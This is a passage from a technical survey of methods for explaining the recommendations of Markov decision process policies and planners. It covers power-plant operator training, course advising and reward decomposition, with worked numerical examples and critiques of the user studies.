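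The student has the same problem. In the two-term example, the prerequisite is a reason to take the harder pair of courses only if she passes both, and she has a 0.7 probability of doing so. If she fails either one, she can no longer earn the reward, so the prerequisite doesn't help her.

The program could explain only the most likely branch, but an action may be worthwhile because of an unlikely one. For example, an operator tests a boiler's safety valve to prevent an explosion that is unlikely even without the test. On the most likely branch, no later step depends on the test, so a causal chain would not explain why she should do it.

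In a classical plan, the chain of reasons for an action ends at the goal. An MDP has rewards instead, and its policy may lower the chance of one reward to raise the chance of another.

For the same reason, a policy's action can rarely be called "needed". The student could take the easier pair of courses and still graduate. The harder pair is better only because its action value is higher, and an explanation has to account for that difference. Proving that a step is or isn't needed doesn't do this. Seegebarth and colleagues recognised that problems with uncertainty call for another approach and pointed to the method of Khan and his co-authors, which is based on how often an action helps to reach states with high rewards.

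### Plan explanation after 2017

In 2017, as research on explainable AI was growing, Fox, Long and Magazzeni set out a research programme for planning in a workshop paper, *Explainable Planning*. They listed questions that a planner should be able to answer, including why it chose an action, why it did not choose something else and why it cannot do what the user wants. A planner can answer the first question with causal links and can answer the last with excuses.

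A program can answer the question about alternatives by adding the user's suggestion to the problem, planning again and comparing the results. If the operator asks why she should not use the bypass valve, the program finds the best plan that uses it and may report that the tank would take an hour longer to fill. Sukkerd and colleagues used a similar comparison for their delivery robot. The comparison is useful only if the user suggests a sensible alternative or the program can find one.

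Another approach starts from the possibility that the user and the planner have different models of the world. In the same year, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues called the task of bringing them closer "model reconciliation", in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In a logical version that other researchers developed later, K_A is the planner's knowledge, K_H is the user's knowledge and q is a statement such as "this plan is valid". An explanation ε is a part of K_A that meets this condition:

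K_H, updated with ε, entails q

If the operator doesn't know that the bypass valve is shut for repairs, that one fact may be the whole explanation. Such an explanation can be much shorter than a causal chain because it leaves out everything she already knows. But the program needs correct information about what she believes, and without it may leave out the fact she was missing. The method also assumes that the planner's model is correct, but an experienced operator may know that the valve is already back in service.

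Researchers have since extended model reconciliation to MDPs. For several years they worked mainly on computing explanations, which users usually received as text messages. Others have turned whole plans into connected prose that includes the causal links, or designed visual displays. In 2025, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues used language models to let people discuss conflicts between goals with a planner in ordinary language.

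These approaches use an explicit model of each action's preconditions and effects. As of 2026, if a learned policy has no such model, someone still has to write or estimate one before a program can explain the policy this way.

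## Explaining a policy's advice by its most relevant variable

An operator may be able to see why she should close a valve just by knowing which reading on her control panel makes that the right action, without following every possible consequence. Between 2005 and 2009, Francisco Elizalde, Enrique Sucar and their colleagues in Mexico built this kind of explanation into an assistant for training power-plant operators.

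### The training assistant

Emergencies in power plants are rare, so new operators have little experience of them and experienced ones may forget what to do. *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, by Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, describes an assistant that let people practise on a simulated combined-cycle plant. Such a plant burns gas to drive one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another. The steam comes from a tank called the drum. If the drum's water level becomes unstable, the operator has to return it to a safe state using two valves, one for incoming water and one for outgoing steam. The model of the plant has four variables: drum pressure, feed-water flow, steam flow and power generation.

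Each session starts with the plant in an abnormal state, and the assistant uses the optimal policy of an MDP to draw up a timed plan for returning it to normal. The assistant then compares the trainee's actions with the plan. If she takes the wrong action, or the right one at the wrong time, the assistant shows her the correct action and explains it. The session ends if she makes a critical error.

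Reyes, Spaan and Sucar describe in *An Intelligent Assistant for Power Plants based on Factored MDPs* how a related assistant, AsistO, obtained its MDP. A program operated the simulated plant at random, recorded the results, and used them to learn a decision tree that predicts the reward and, for each action, a network that predicts the next state. Value iteration then produced the policy. An expert operator judged the policy near-optimal in most states of a simple ten-state version.

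### What the trainee sees

At first, a domain expert wrote the explanations by hand. Each one gave the recommended action, highlighted one variable on a diagram of the plant, and stated a reason in words. In one example, the plant is generating no power. The diagram highlights generation, and the text gives the lack of generation as the main reason to close the feed-water valve.

Each of the expert's explanations centred on the variable the expert considered most important in the current state. Writing them took a lot of time, so the group set out to produce them automatically. The MDP provides the action, a calculation selects the variable, and a knowledge base provides the words.

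The knowledge base consists of frames, each of which records what the designers know about one thing, with a slot for each attribute. A frame can inherit information from a more general one, as the frame for the feed-water valve does from the frame for control valves. Actions, components and variables have separate hierarchies, and links between the hierarchies record which actions affect a component and which variables belong to it. To write an explanation, the program looks up the recommended action and the selected variable and follows the links to the component involved. It then fills a template with the purpose of the action, the importance of the variable and the main features of the component.

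The trainee's level determines how far up the hierarchy the program goes. An advanced operator gets a short text about the feed-water valve. An intermediate one also gets information about control valves, and a novice gets general facts about valves as well. This method is simpler than Wallis and Shortliffe's prototype, which needed a complexity score for every concept, but the designers still have to write all the frames.

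### Two stages for choosing the variable

The program looks for the variable that makes the most difference in the current state s. For each variable X, it considers a set of neighbouring states, N_X(s), which contains s itself and every state that differs from s only in X. The first stage measures the spread of values in this set:

spread_X(s) = max V(s′) − min V(s′), for s′ in N_X(s)

The variable with the largest spread is the relevant variable. In an invented example, the plant has only two variables, each with two settings, and the MDP gives these values:

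| | Generation on | Generation off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure low | 20 | 9 |
| Pressure high | 14 | 8 |

Suppose pressure is high and generation is off, so the state has a value of 8. Lowering the pressure alone would raise the value to 9, a spread of 1. Restoring generation alone would raise it to 14, a spread of 6. The program therefore selects generation, highlights it in the diagram and bases the text on it.

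If two variables have the same spread, the second stage counts how many of the neighbouring states have a different best action, where π* is the optimal policy:

count_X(s) = number of states s′ in N_X(s) with π*(s′) ≠ π*(s)

Suppose the value for high pressure with generation on were 9 instead of 14. Both variables would then have a spread of 1. If the policy opens the feed-water valve whenever generation is on and closes it whenever generation is off, only a change in generation alters the best action. Generation therefore scores one to pressure's zero and is the more relevant variable.

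The group's two descriptions of the first stage differ slightly. The workshop paper's formal definition lets the neighbouring states differ from s in a variable *other* than X, which would credit X with the effects of other variables. The conference version, *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008), changes only X, which is clearly the intended meaning. But it describes the measure as the largest change from the current value, while the workshop paper's formula gives the full spread.

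The two measures are the same for a variable with two settings but can differ for one with three. If the three settings give values of 5, 10 and 14 and the current state has a value of 10, the spread is 9 but the largest change is 5. Another variable with a spread of 7 whose current value is at one end of its range has a largest change of 7, so it would rank above the first variable by largest change despite its smaller spread.

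### What the group measured

Elizalde and colleagues tested the expert's handwritten explanations on 10 potential users with different amounts of experience in operating power plants. The users, divided into two groups, practised handling emergencies on the simulator. The assistant recommended actions and pointed out errors to both groups, but gave explanations to only one. Everyone then faced similar situations without the assistant, and the researchers counted how many attempts each person needed to reach the goal without an error. They report that the group given explanations did significantly better.

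This is a better test than asking people what they like, because the users had to act on what they had learned. It also separates the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. But 10 people is a very small sample, and the result doesn't show whether the highlighted variable, the diagram or the text helped. The experiment also didn't test whether explanations helped users notice a wrong recommendation.

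Elizalde and colleagues first checked whether the automatic method selected the same variable as the expert. It did in all 10 cases they examined, although in some of them several variables tied in the first stage. Picking one of the four variables at random each time would match all 10 choices about once in a million attempts. But random choice is a weak baseline if the expert named the same variable in most cases, since a rule that always picked that variable would also have scored well.

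The conference version compares the two stages as separate rules on 30 states. Both generally agreed with the expert, and the researchers preferred the spread of values because it gave more specific results. In 2009 the group reported that complete automatic explanations were similar to the expert's. This suggests that the automatic explanations might help trainees as much as the handwritten ones had, but the comparison did not measure learning. In the follow-up study that the group had planned in 2008, any benefit could have come from the advice alone, because the study was to compare trainees who had the assistant and its automatic explanations with trainees who had only the simulator.

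### When the variable is the wrong reason

The first stage measures how much a variable affects the value of the state, but a variable can affect that value without affecting which action is best. Suppose the policy in the invented plant opens the feed-water valve only when pressure is low and generation is on, and closes it in the other three states. With pressure high and generation off, the program still selects generation. The trainee reads that she should close the valve because the plant is generating no power, and may conclude that she should open it once generation returns. But the policy would still close it, because the pressure would still be high.

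The value rises from 8 to 14 when generation returns because the plant is then in better condition, regardless of how the valve should be set. The second stage would give both variables a count of zero, suggesting that neither determines the action alone. But the program uses that stage only to break ties, and there is no tie here. The program also changes only one variable at a time, so it never reaches the one state where the advice is different.

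A variable with many settings has an advantage in both stages. If feed-water flow has ten levels, the second stage compares the current state with nine others, so the count can reach nine, whereas the count for a variable with two settings cannot exceed one.

Some of the neighbouring states may be impossible. A steam turbine cannot generate power without steam, but if the program changes only the steam flow, it may compare the current state with one in which the flow is zero and generation is on. When a model comes from recorded data, its value for such a state is a guess, because the simulator cannot produce one. In the AsistO experiments, random operation also left regions of possible readings unexplored. A large spread may therefore be due to an error in an untested part of the model.

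A state can help explain the advice even if it cannot be reached from the current one. For example, a student who failed a prerequisite cannot undo the failure, but the failure is a good explanation of the advice if the policy would have recommended other courses had she passed.

The variable that matters may also be missing from the model. Reyes and colleagues give the example of a sudden loss of electrical load, when the plant's customers stop drawing power. The water level in the drum rises as the steam and water settle into a new balance. A conventional controller responds by closing the feed-water valve, although the drum needs more water. The sensors may not detect the loss of load directly, and an MDP without a variable for it cannot take it into account. An explanation based on that MDP could only highlight a variable it includes, such as pressure, which would draw the operator's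 attention to a symptom. Reyes and colleagues were extending AsistO to partially observable MDPs, which assign probabilities to conditions the sensors cannot detect.

Even when the program selects the right variable, the trainee does not learn how the future depends on it. "Generation is off" describes only the present, although V(s) includes all the later rewards. She cannot tell how soon leaving the valve open would cause trouble, or how likely the trouble is. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, explain an action by its effects over many steps. The text from the frames can describe the purpose of closing a valve, but the designers wrote it without consulting the transition probabilities. If a frame gives the purpose as protecting the drum, the trainee will read this even when the policy closes the valve for some other reason. Swartout had avoided this problem in XPLAIN by deriving the program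 and its explanations from the same facts.

### Looking for the causes of an action

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) starts from the action instead of the value. It classifies the method of Elizalde and his co-authors as a heuristic that compares hypothetical states without a formal analysis of causes, and replaces it with a definition from the theory of causation. One or more variables are a cause of the action if setting them differently would change the action, possibly after changing some other variables, called the witness. Changing all or part of the witness alone must not change the action.

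In the valve example, generation is a cause with pressure as its witness, because lowering the pressure alone does not change the advice, but restoring generation once the pressure is low does. Pressure is a cause in the same way, with generation as its witness. The two together are also a cause, without a witness.

An algorithm called MeanRESP gives each cause X a responsibility score:

ρ(X) = σ / (t · (1 + β))

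β is the number of variables in the witness, and t is the number of combinations of settings that the algorithm tries for witnesses of that size. For each combination that passes the test for a witness, the algorithm works out what fraction of X's settings would change the action, and σ is the sum of these fractions. It starts with no witness and increases β until it finds a score above zero.

Generation scores zero without a witness. With pressure as the witness, the algorithm tries both pressure settings, so t = 2. At high pressure, neither generation setting changes the action. At low pressure, one of the two does, so σ = 1/2 and the score is 0.5 / (2 × 2) = 0.125. Pressure also scores 0.125. The pair scores 0.25 because one of its four combinations changes the action without a witness.

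The pair therefore ranks first, and it shows the trainee the condition she needs, which is that the policy would open the valve only if the pressure fell and generation returned. Nashed and colleagues also find it helpful to keep only minimal causes, which are causes that contain no smaller cause. Here that filter would discard the pair and leave two single variables with equal scores, which is less informative.

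Because σ uses fractions, a variable with ten levels has no automatic advantage over one with two. Nashed and colleagues treat this correction as optional, but note that omitting it may understate a single variable's importance relative to a set of variables or a variable with more levels.

They are less successful with states that cannot occur. They point out that Elizalde's method may compare the current state with one the system cannot reach from there, but MeanRESP also tries every combination of settings without checking whether the system can reach it. The designer has to exclude impossible combinations herself, such as a turbine that runs without steam.

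To explain how an action depends on the future, Nashed and colleagues use a separate search. For each state s′ that may follow the current one, they calculate its influence under policy π:

I(s, s′) = |P(s′ | s, π(s)) · V(s′)| / |V(s)|

If all values have the same sign, this is roughly the share of the current value that comes from s′. The search keeps the most influential next states, repeats the calculation from each of them up to a chosen number of steps, and builds the explanation from what the resulting states have in common.

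In one example, a robot turns left at a junction. The turn has a 0.6 probability of taking it towards a goal with a reward of −50 and a 0.4 probability of taking it towards one with a reward of 80. The search finds that the less likely goal contributes most to the expected value. An explanation based on the most likely outcome would have made the turn look senseless.

The same framework can keep the state fixed and vary the model, to find which rewards or transition probabilities cause the action. In another version of the robot's problem, the designer has given a small positive reward for repairs, and the robot repeatedly returns to the repair station to collect it. The reward of 80 was a cause of the robot's turn when repairs carried a small penalty, but changing it now makes no difference, because the robot never goes to that goal. This strongly suggests to the designer that the reward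 for repairs is wrong. The relevant-variable method could not have provided this clue, because it varies only the state.

Checking every set of variables is too slow for larger problems, so MeanRESP takes random samples instead. Any cause it finds this way meets the definition, but it may miss others. After 30 samples, the chance of missing a cause with a score of 0.1 is at most about 4%, according to a bound that Nashed and colleagues derive. If the policy is a neural network, the algorithm can still vary the inputs, but it has no explicit rewards or transition probabilities to examine.

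These methods explain why a policy chose an action, but not why the action led to a particular outcome. If an operator closes the valve as advised and the pressure still rises, the methods do not explain what went wrong.

Nashed and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, participants significantly preferred the causal explanations to those from existing heuristic methods. The second examined whether people's preferences depend on how much control they have over a self-driving car. Both studies measured preferences, whereas the small experiment in Mexico measured whether people could control the plant after the explanations had stopped.

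## The smallest set of reasons that justifies an action

An operator may know which reading matters most without knowing what closing the valve will achieve. Khan and colleagues at Waterloo explained an action by its likely outcomes. Their program showed a student only enough of these outcomes to establish that no other choice was better.

### Too many true sentences

The group's first program could produce reasons but had no good way to choose among them. *Explaining Recommendations Generated by MDPs* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2008) described explanations in terms of scenarios. A scenario is the set of all states that share certain values, such as every state in which the student has passed six electives, whatever her grades. The program looked for scenarios with high rewards and filled in the gaps in template sentences. For a student who had taken no electives, it recommended CS343 and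 CS448. Its stated reason was that they gave her a 73.51% chance of passing six electives and covering all three areas, the highest of any pair of courses.

The program ranked sentences about several rewards above sentences about one, and immediate rewards above later ones. The researchers based this order on a guess about what students would find convincing. They also let an expert add scenarios that the model doesn't reward directly, such as covering two areas by the end of the first term. With these additions, the program could fill in more than 450 templates for the same student. The number fell to 40 after she passed two courses and to nine after she passed four.

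More seriously, a sentence could be true of a bad recommendation. For example, a pair of courses may give the best chance of covering three areas but make passing six courses so unlikely that the pair is a poor choice overall. The group's 2009 paper therefore added a test of whether a set of sentences proves that an action is best.

### How often a policy reaches a state

The test uses occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency of a state, λ(s′), is the expected number of times that a policy π reaches state s′ from a starting state s₀. It satisfies this equation:

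λ(s′) = δ(s′, s₀) + γ · Σₛ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · λ(s)

The term δ(s′, s₀) is 1 if s′ is the starting state and 0 otherwise, so it counts the initial visit. Every other visit comes from a state the policy reached one step earlier. If γ is below 1, later visits count for less. The frequency of a scenario is the sum of the frequencies of its states.

If a scenario can occur only once, its frequency is its probability. A student finishes her last term only once, so a frequency of 0.86 for finishing it with six electives means an 86% chance. A scenario that can recur, such as a pump running, can have a frequency above 1.

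Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy:

V(s₀) = Σₛ λ(s) · R(s, π(s))

The Bellman equation computes the same total one step at a time, while this version shows how much each kind of state contributes. In the course-advising model, each of the two degree requirements is either met or unmet, so the program can group all 117.4 million states into four scenarios, and the sum has only four terms.

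Each term can become a sentence in one of three forms:

1. If the recommended action reaches the scenario far more often than any alternative, the sentence describes it as the only action likely to do so about λ times.
2. If its frequency is the highest but not by much, the sentence gives the frequency and adds that it is as high as for any other action.
3. Otherwise, the sentence gives only the frequency.

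The first two forms also have versions for scenarios that the recommended action reaches least often. Khan and colleagues counted a frequency as far higher if it was at least twice the next highest. The sentences never mention reward points, which Poupart and colleagues considered harder to understand.

### When the reasons are enough

The program gives each term in the explanation its full contribution. For each term it leaves out, it assumes the lowest reward that the variable can have. Khan, Poupart and Black, in *Automated Explanations for MDP Policies*, a short restatement from 2011, write the worth of a set of terms E as:

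V_E = Σ λᵢ · rᵢ (terms i in E) + Σ λⱼ · r_min (terms j not in E)

The explanation is sufficient if V_E is higher than the action value Q(s₀, a) of every alternative action a. Since no reward is below the minimum, V_E can never exceed the true value of the recommended action, so a sufficient explanation can exist only for an action whose true value is higher than that of every alternative. A minimal sufficient explanation is a sufficient explanation with the fewest terms.

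The worst-case assumption matters most when some rewards are negative. Suppose a model deducts 30 points for an explosion. If omitted terms counted as zero, the program could make a dangerous action look best by leaving out the explosion. Under the worst-case assumption, the program has to include the low risk of an explosion whenever the recommendation depends on it.

The program finds the explanation in five steps:

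1. For each value of each reward variable, it finds the scenario that earns that value.
2. It calculates how often each available action, followed by the optimal policy, reaches each scenario.
3. For each scenario, it calculates the gain from including the term, λ · (r − r_min).
4. It adds terms in order of gain, largest first, until V_E exceeds the action value of the best alternative.
5. It puts each included term into one of the three sentence forms.

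Taking the largest gains first ensures that no smaller set would have passed. If an alternative is exactly as good, no set passes, because V_E cannot exceed that alternative's value. The papers sometimes state the condition as "at least as high", and the full set of terms then passes even in a tie.

The second step takes the most time because, in the worst case, the work grows with the cube of the number of states. The program saves time by merging states with identical frequencies. With the policy already computed, a laptop of the time produced an explanation in about one second for course advising and four seconds for handwashing.

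### A worked example

In a hypothetical plant with three steps left to run, the model gives 10 points for each step with the pump running and 4 for each step at normal pressure. The minimum for both is 0. The program recommends servicing the pump now, and the only alternative is to carry on.

| | Steps with pump running | Steps at normal pressure | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service now | 1.8 | 2.9 | 18 + 11.6 = 29.6 |
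| Carry on | 1.5 | 1.2 | 15 + 4.8 = 19.8 |

The program starts with the running pump, which has the largest gain, 18 points. That is less than the 19.8 needed, so the program adds normal pressure, which brings the total to 29.6. The operator reads that servicing will probably keep the pump running about 1.8 times, as often as any other action would, and that it is the only action likely to give normal pressure about 2.9 times. The claim about pressure is stronger because 2.9 is more than twice 1.2.

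If carrying on gave only 1.2 steps with the pump running, its value would be 12 + 4.8 = 16.8. The pump's 18 points would then be enough to justify the action, and the program's explanation would not include pressure.

The choice of reasons does not depend on the scale of the rewards. If the designer added 5 points to the reward at every step, both action values would rise by 15. The pump alone would be worth 33 against 34.8, so the operator would still need both reasons. Khan and colleagues wanted this property so that a designer who sees a different explanation knows that the model itself has changed.

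However, the shorter explanation arguably gives the operator the less important reason. When carrying on is worth 16.8, servicing leads by 6 points on the pump and by 6.8 on pressure. The program mentions only the pump because it ranks reasons by their total contribution, not by how much they differ between the two actions. The same thing happens in Poupart and colleagues' example, where the best action is worth 162 and the runner-up 93. Covering three areas contributes 95 points, which already exceeds 93, so it is the only reason the student gets. But the best action leads by 27 points on areas and by 42 on passing six electives. The computer operators Klein interviewed explained their choices by what distinguished the options, and by that standard the program should have mentioned the electives.

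### How many reasons the program needed

Khan and colleagues generated explanations for 182 states of the course-advising model and 382 states of the handwashing model. The handwashing model has three reward variables with 19 values in total.

| Terms in the explanation | Course-advising states | Handwashing states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 0 |
| 2 | 48 | 142 |
| 3 | 0 | 94 |
| 4 | 0 | 119 |
| 5 | Not possible | 2 |
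| 6 | Not possible | 25 |

The course-advising result is less impressive than it looks, because the program can never need more than two of the four terms. An unmet requirement already earns the minimum reward, so including its term adds nothing. The handwashing result is better evidence, since as many as 16 terms could have added something and the program never needed more than six.

Explanations were generally longer when the best two actions were closer in value. In the course-advising states that needed one term, the second-best action was worth 46% of the best on average, compared with 81% in the states that needed two.

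In one handwashing state, the program recommended doing nothing. Its two reasons were that the person would reach the end of the task with clean, dry hands about 0.71 times and that the system would issue no prompt about 12.71 times. The second figure is a discounted count, with a maximum of just under 20 over the model's 100 steps, but a nurse could easily read it as a plain count of steps. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that users may need to be told about the discount. They meant these explanations for nurses and other carers but tested only the course advice with people.

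### What students and advisers thought

The researchers recruited 37 computer science students at Waterloo and showed each of them five recommendations. Three came with the program's explanations, which gave 111 judgements, and two came with explanations from human advisers.

| Judgement of the program's explanation | Number of 111 |
|---|---|
| Understood it without other information | 65 (59%) |
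| Believed it was accurate | 84 (76%) |
| Wanted information beyond what it gave | 77 (69%) |
| Found extra information in it that helped with the decision | 79 (71%) |
| Disagreed with the recommendation at first | 26 (23%) |

After reading the explanation, students changed their minds in nine of the 26 cases of disagreement. In most of the others, they still disagreed because the model left something out. Most requests for more information were also about the model. Some students wanted it to consider their interests, their career plans and the difficulty of the courses. Others asked how the program had calculated the probabilities, how many student records it had used, or what the figures were for other courses.

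The percentages are less precise than they would be with 111 independent judgements, because each student gave three and one person's answers tend to be alike. The margin of error on the 59% would be about 9 percentage points if all the judgements were independent, and about 16 points if each student had given the same answer all three times.

The nine changes of mind are also hard to interpret. Khan and colleagues do not report how often an adviser's explanation changed a student's mind, or how often students would have changed their minds after thinking again without an explanation. The program can produce a sufficient explanation only for an action that is optimal in its model, so students were right to agree with it only where the model was right.

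The study also did not test the wording most likely to confuse people. A sample explanation in Poupart and colleagues' slides gives the student "about 79% chance" of completing six electives, which the templates would have expressed as "0.79 times". Students may have understood the percentage easily, but that is little evidence that a nurse would understand "12.71 times".

Students also compared the program's explanations with the advisers'. The percentages show which they preferred on each point.

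| | Adviser's only | Program's only | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most convincing | 32% | 11% | 57% |
| Most trustworthy | 38% | 16% | 46% |
| Easiest to understand | 65% | 3% | 32% |

Khan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of explanation complement each other. But the students gave up nothing by asking for both, and those who chose only one preferred the adviser's explanation on every point. Asked about using such a system online, 89% of the students said they would consult it before meeting an adviser and 70% said they would afterwards. These answers show interest, but not what the students would do when registering for real courses.

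The advisers who saw the explanations thought these would help struggling students notice requirements they might miss. The advisers also wanted to use the model's probabilities to check their own beliefs about which courses were hard. They doubted that the program could replace them, because it left out many of the things they discuss with students.

### Comparing two actions

A student who reads a sufficient explanation has to trust that it is sufficient, because she cannot check. In the example with values of 162 and 93, she learns that she has a 0.95 chance of covering three areas. The program has verified that 95 points is more than 93, but the explanation does not show her the 93.

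Students in the study repeatedly asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they preferred, so Khan and colleagues extended the program to present the minimal sufficient explanation and then show the same terms for the action the student has in mind. In the first version of the pump example, the operator would see 1.8 against 1.5 for the pump and 2.9 against 1.2 for pressure, the only two factors that matter in that model.

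The comparison can be misleading when the program has left out a term. Suppose each degree requirement is worth 100 points and the student asks about another pair of courses:

| | Chance of covering three areas | Chance of passing six electives | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended pair | 0.95 | 0.20 | 115 |
| Student's pair | 0.50 | 0.40 | 90 |

Covering the areas is worth 95 points, which is more than 90, so the program needs to give only this reason. The student sees that her chance of covering the areas is 0.95 with the recommended pair and 0.50 with her own, but not that her own pair would double her chance of passing six electives. She most needs that fact if she cares more about the electives than the designer assumed.

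The sentences also cannot show that the model is right. Khan and colleagues state in their 2011 paper that the sentences can be used to argue only that an action is optimal given the model's probabilities and rewards. Khan notes that a designer could instead choose the sentences most likely to persuade users, but he wanted to help people judge whether the model was correct.

### Changing the model when an expert disagrees

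Khan's method for revising an MDP after an expert rejects its advice assumes that the rewards and the discount factor are correct and adjusts only the transition probabilities. The expert supplies a state s and the action a* that she considers best there. The program then looks for probabilities that satisfy

Q(s, a*) ≥ Q(s, a) + δ for every other action a

with δ as large as possible. If δ is zero or more, the revised model agrees with the expert. If several of the expert's choices contradict one another, δ stays negative, and the program looks for the model with the smallest violation.

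An action value multiplies probabilities from successive steps. In the earlier two-term example, the harder pair of courses had a 0.7 chance of success this term and a 0.8 chance next term, for an action value of 56. The easier pair had a value of 47.5. If an adviser insists that the easier pair is better, and the program adjusts only the harder pair's two probabilities, p and q, then p and q must satisfy 100 · p · q ≤ 47.5. Standard linear methods cannot handle this constraint because it multiplies two unknowns.

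Khan adjusts the probabilities for one step at a time and holds the others fixed, which makes each adjustment a linear problem. If q stays at 0.8, p has to fall to about 0.59, and if p stays at 0.7, q has to fall to about 0.68. The program cycles through the steps, and δ never decreases between rounds. It can still get stuck at a poor solution, so it restarts several times from random values. For large factored models, it adjusts the probabilities for one variable at a time and estimates action values from sampled sequences of events.

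The example also shows a limit of the method, since the adviser's choice implies that p or q is too high but doesn't show which. Khan found a similar problem in a small fault-diagnosis model with four causes and four tests. When he treated each state separately, the revised model was consistent with the expert's choices but further from the true model than the one he had started with. The factored version did better because it had fewer probabilities to adjust and preserved the structure of the problem.

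The assumption that the rewards are correct is also doubtful for course advising, where most of the students' objections were about preferences the model left out. If an adviser rejects a course because it does not interest the student, the program can respond only by changing a probability, such as the student's chance of passing.

Khan also used records of experts diagnosing faults in a manufacturing plant. Over seven weeks, 157 sessions yielded 32 usable constraints, and the largest part of the resulting model had more than 14 million states. Nobody knew the true probabilities, so he sampled 100 models that satisfied all 32 constraints and treated them as the truth. Models refined with only some of the constraints moved closer to the sampled models. This suggests that some of an expert's choices help to predict the rest, but it does not show that the new probabilities match how the machines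 behave. Because the constraints came from tests the experts had chosen in the sessions, not from explanations they had rejected, Khan did not test the full cycle of explanation, disagreement and correction.

### Reward decomposition

A reinforcement-learning program that stores only action values has no transition probabilities from which to calculate occupancy frequencies. It can, however, learn a separate action value for each type of reward. Erwig, Fern and colleagues, in *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, did this for a game in which a program collects fruit and avoids lightning. In 2019 Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed the idea into a general method. For reward types c, the total action value is

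Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

In the pump example, servicing would have a value of 18 for the pump and 11.6 for pressure, the same contributions as before. But the program would learn the 18 points directly, with no record that they stand for 1.8 steps. The explanation would therefore give the user reward points, which Khan and colleagues had deliberately left out.

The separate values are useful only if they all describe the same future. After an action a leads from state s to s′, Juozapaitis and colleagues move Q_c(s, a) towards

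r_c + γ · Q_c(s′, a⁺)

Here r_c is the reward of type c that the program has received, and a⁺ is the action with the highest *total* value in s′. An earlier method called HRA instead calculated the value for each reward type using the next action that was best for that type alone. In a small grid game, a program trained with HRA stood directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall until the game ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the game. The program's value for gold was based on going on to collect gold, while its value for treasure was based on taking the treasure. Adding the two made waiting look better than taking the treasure. The researchers could see the false expectation of gold once they displayed the values separately.

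Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each separate value converges to the right one with the corrected update when the program stores its values in a table. They also applied the method to neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

To explain why the program prefers action a₁ to a₂, they calculate the difference for each reward type, Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂), and draw the differences as bars. If there are too many bars, the program selects two sets of reasons:

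- **For a₁:** the fewest positive differences whose sum exceeds the total size of all the negative ones.
- **Against a₁:** the fewest negative differences whose total size exceeds the sum of the first set without its smallest member. They show why every reason in the first set is necessary.

The first rule is the same as the one Klein proposed for his WHY command in 1987. In his printer example, the second rule would add the user's delay, which WHY did not mention. Under the second rule, the student in the example above would also learn that her own courses give her a better chance of passing six electives.

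Juozapaitis and colleagues describe Khan's test as stricter and expect it to give longer explanations, because it assumes the worst about everything it leaves out. Its explanation is longer in the first pump example, where Khan's method needs two reasons. Both of the new sets are empty because servicing has no disadvantages, so the operator needs to know only that servicing is better on both counts.

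Their case studies were meant for specialists in reinforcement learning. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested reward bars on 124 non-experts, who tried to understand a program playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw reward bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect the program's choice), both or neither. Only those who saw both understood the program significantly better than those who saw neither.

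Reward decomposition was still in use in 2025, when *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* listed several methods that combine it with other kinds of explanation. Among the methods that explain an action by its expected outcomes, the survey counted 16 that describe future states and 10 that describe future rewards.

Ruggeri, Russo and Inam (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, separate outcomes by time instead of by reward type. Their program learns the expected outcome at each future step after an action, for both the best action and alternatives. They report that the explanations were accurate and helped designers adjust the rewards to match what people wanted. An occupancy frequency loses this timing because it adds up all the steps. In the pump example, the chances that the pump is running at each of the three steps might be 0, 0.9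 and 0.9 with servicing, and 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 with carrying on. The totals are 1.8 and 1.5, but an operator who sees only these does not learn that servicing means stopping the pump now.

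## Arguments and past cases for users without training in probability

A student who reads that she will pass six electives "about 0.79 times" has to interpret a probability before she can use the advice. To avoid this, Thomas Dodson, Nicholas Mattei, Judy Goldsmith and Joshua Guerin at the University of Kentucky designed a course-advising program that gives its reasons in ordinary sentences without numbers and selects those most likely to convince the student.

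### Convincing a student who has not agreed

In *A Natural Language Argumentation Interface for Explanation Generation in Markov Decision Processes* (2011), Dodson, Mattei and Goldsmith distinguished arguments from explanations. An explanation tells someone why a statement is true when both people already accept it, while an argument is for someone who still doubts it. They call their program's output an argument because a student has not yet accepted that a recommended course is good for her.

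This aim affects which reasons an explanation gives. Khan and colleagues' minimal sufficient explanations account for enough of the reward to prove that no other action is better. The Kentucky designers call that approach "most coverage" and their own "most convincing". They look for the true statements, and the wording, that will influence students most. They described their belief that this works better on the average person as an intuition.

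The program's explanations also take into account how people think about time. An MDP with a discount factor shrinks rewards by the same proportion at every step, but psychologists had found that people give much more weight to rewards in the near future. The program therefore justifies a long-term plan by describing its effect on the student's next course.

The Kentucky model has about 2,400 states, far fewer than the Waterloo one. It covers five courses for a minor in computer science, plus calculus and the student's high school grades, and it recommends one course at a time. A good grade earns 4 points and a pass earns 2, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Calculus earns no points, but students who take it tend to do better in discrete mathematics and algorithm design. The designers included it to check that the program could justify a course with no reward of its own.

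### Comparing sequences of two courses

The program works out what each possible first course would do for each possible next one. It calculates the value of taking action a₁ now and a₂ next, then following the policy:

V₂(s, a₁, a₂) = R(s) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a₁) · [ R(s′) + γ · Σₛ″ P(s″ | s′, a₂) · V(s″) ]

Later rewards still count, because V(s″) includes them, but the student reads only about the next course. For each next action a, the program compares starting with the recommended action a* and starting with an alternative aᵢ:

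Δ(aᵢ, a) = V₂(s, a*, a) − V₂(s, aᵢ, a)

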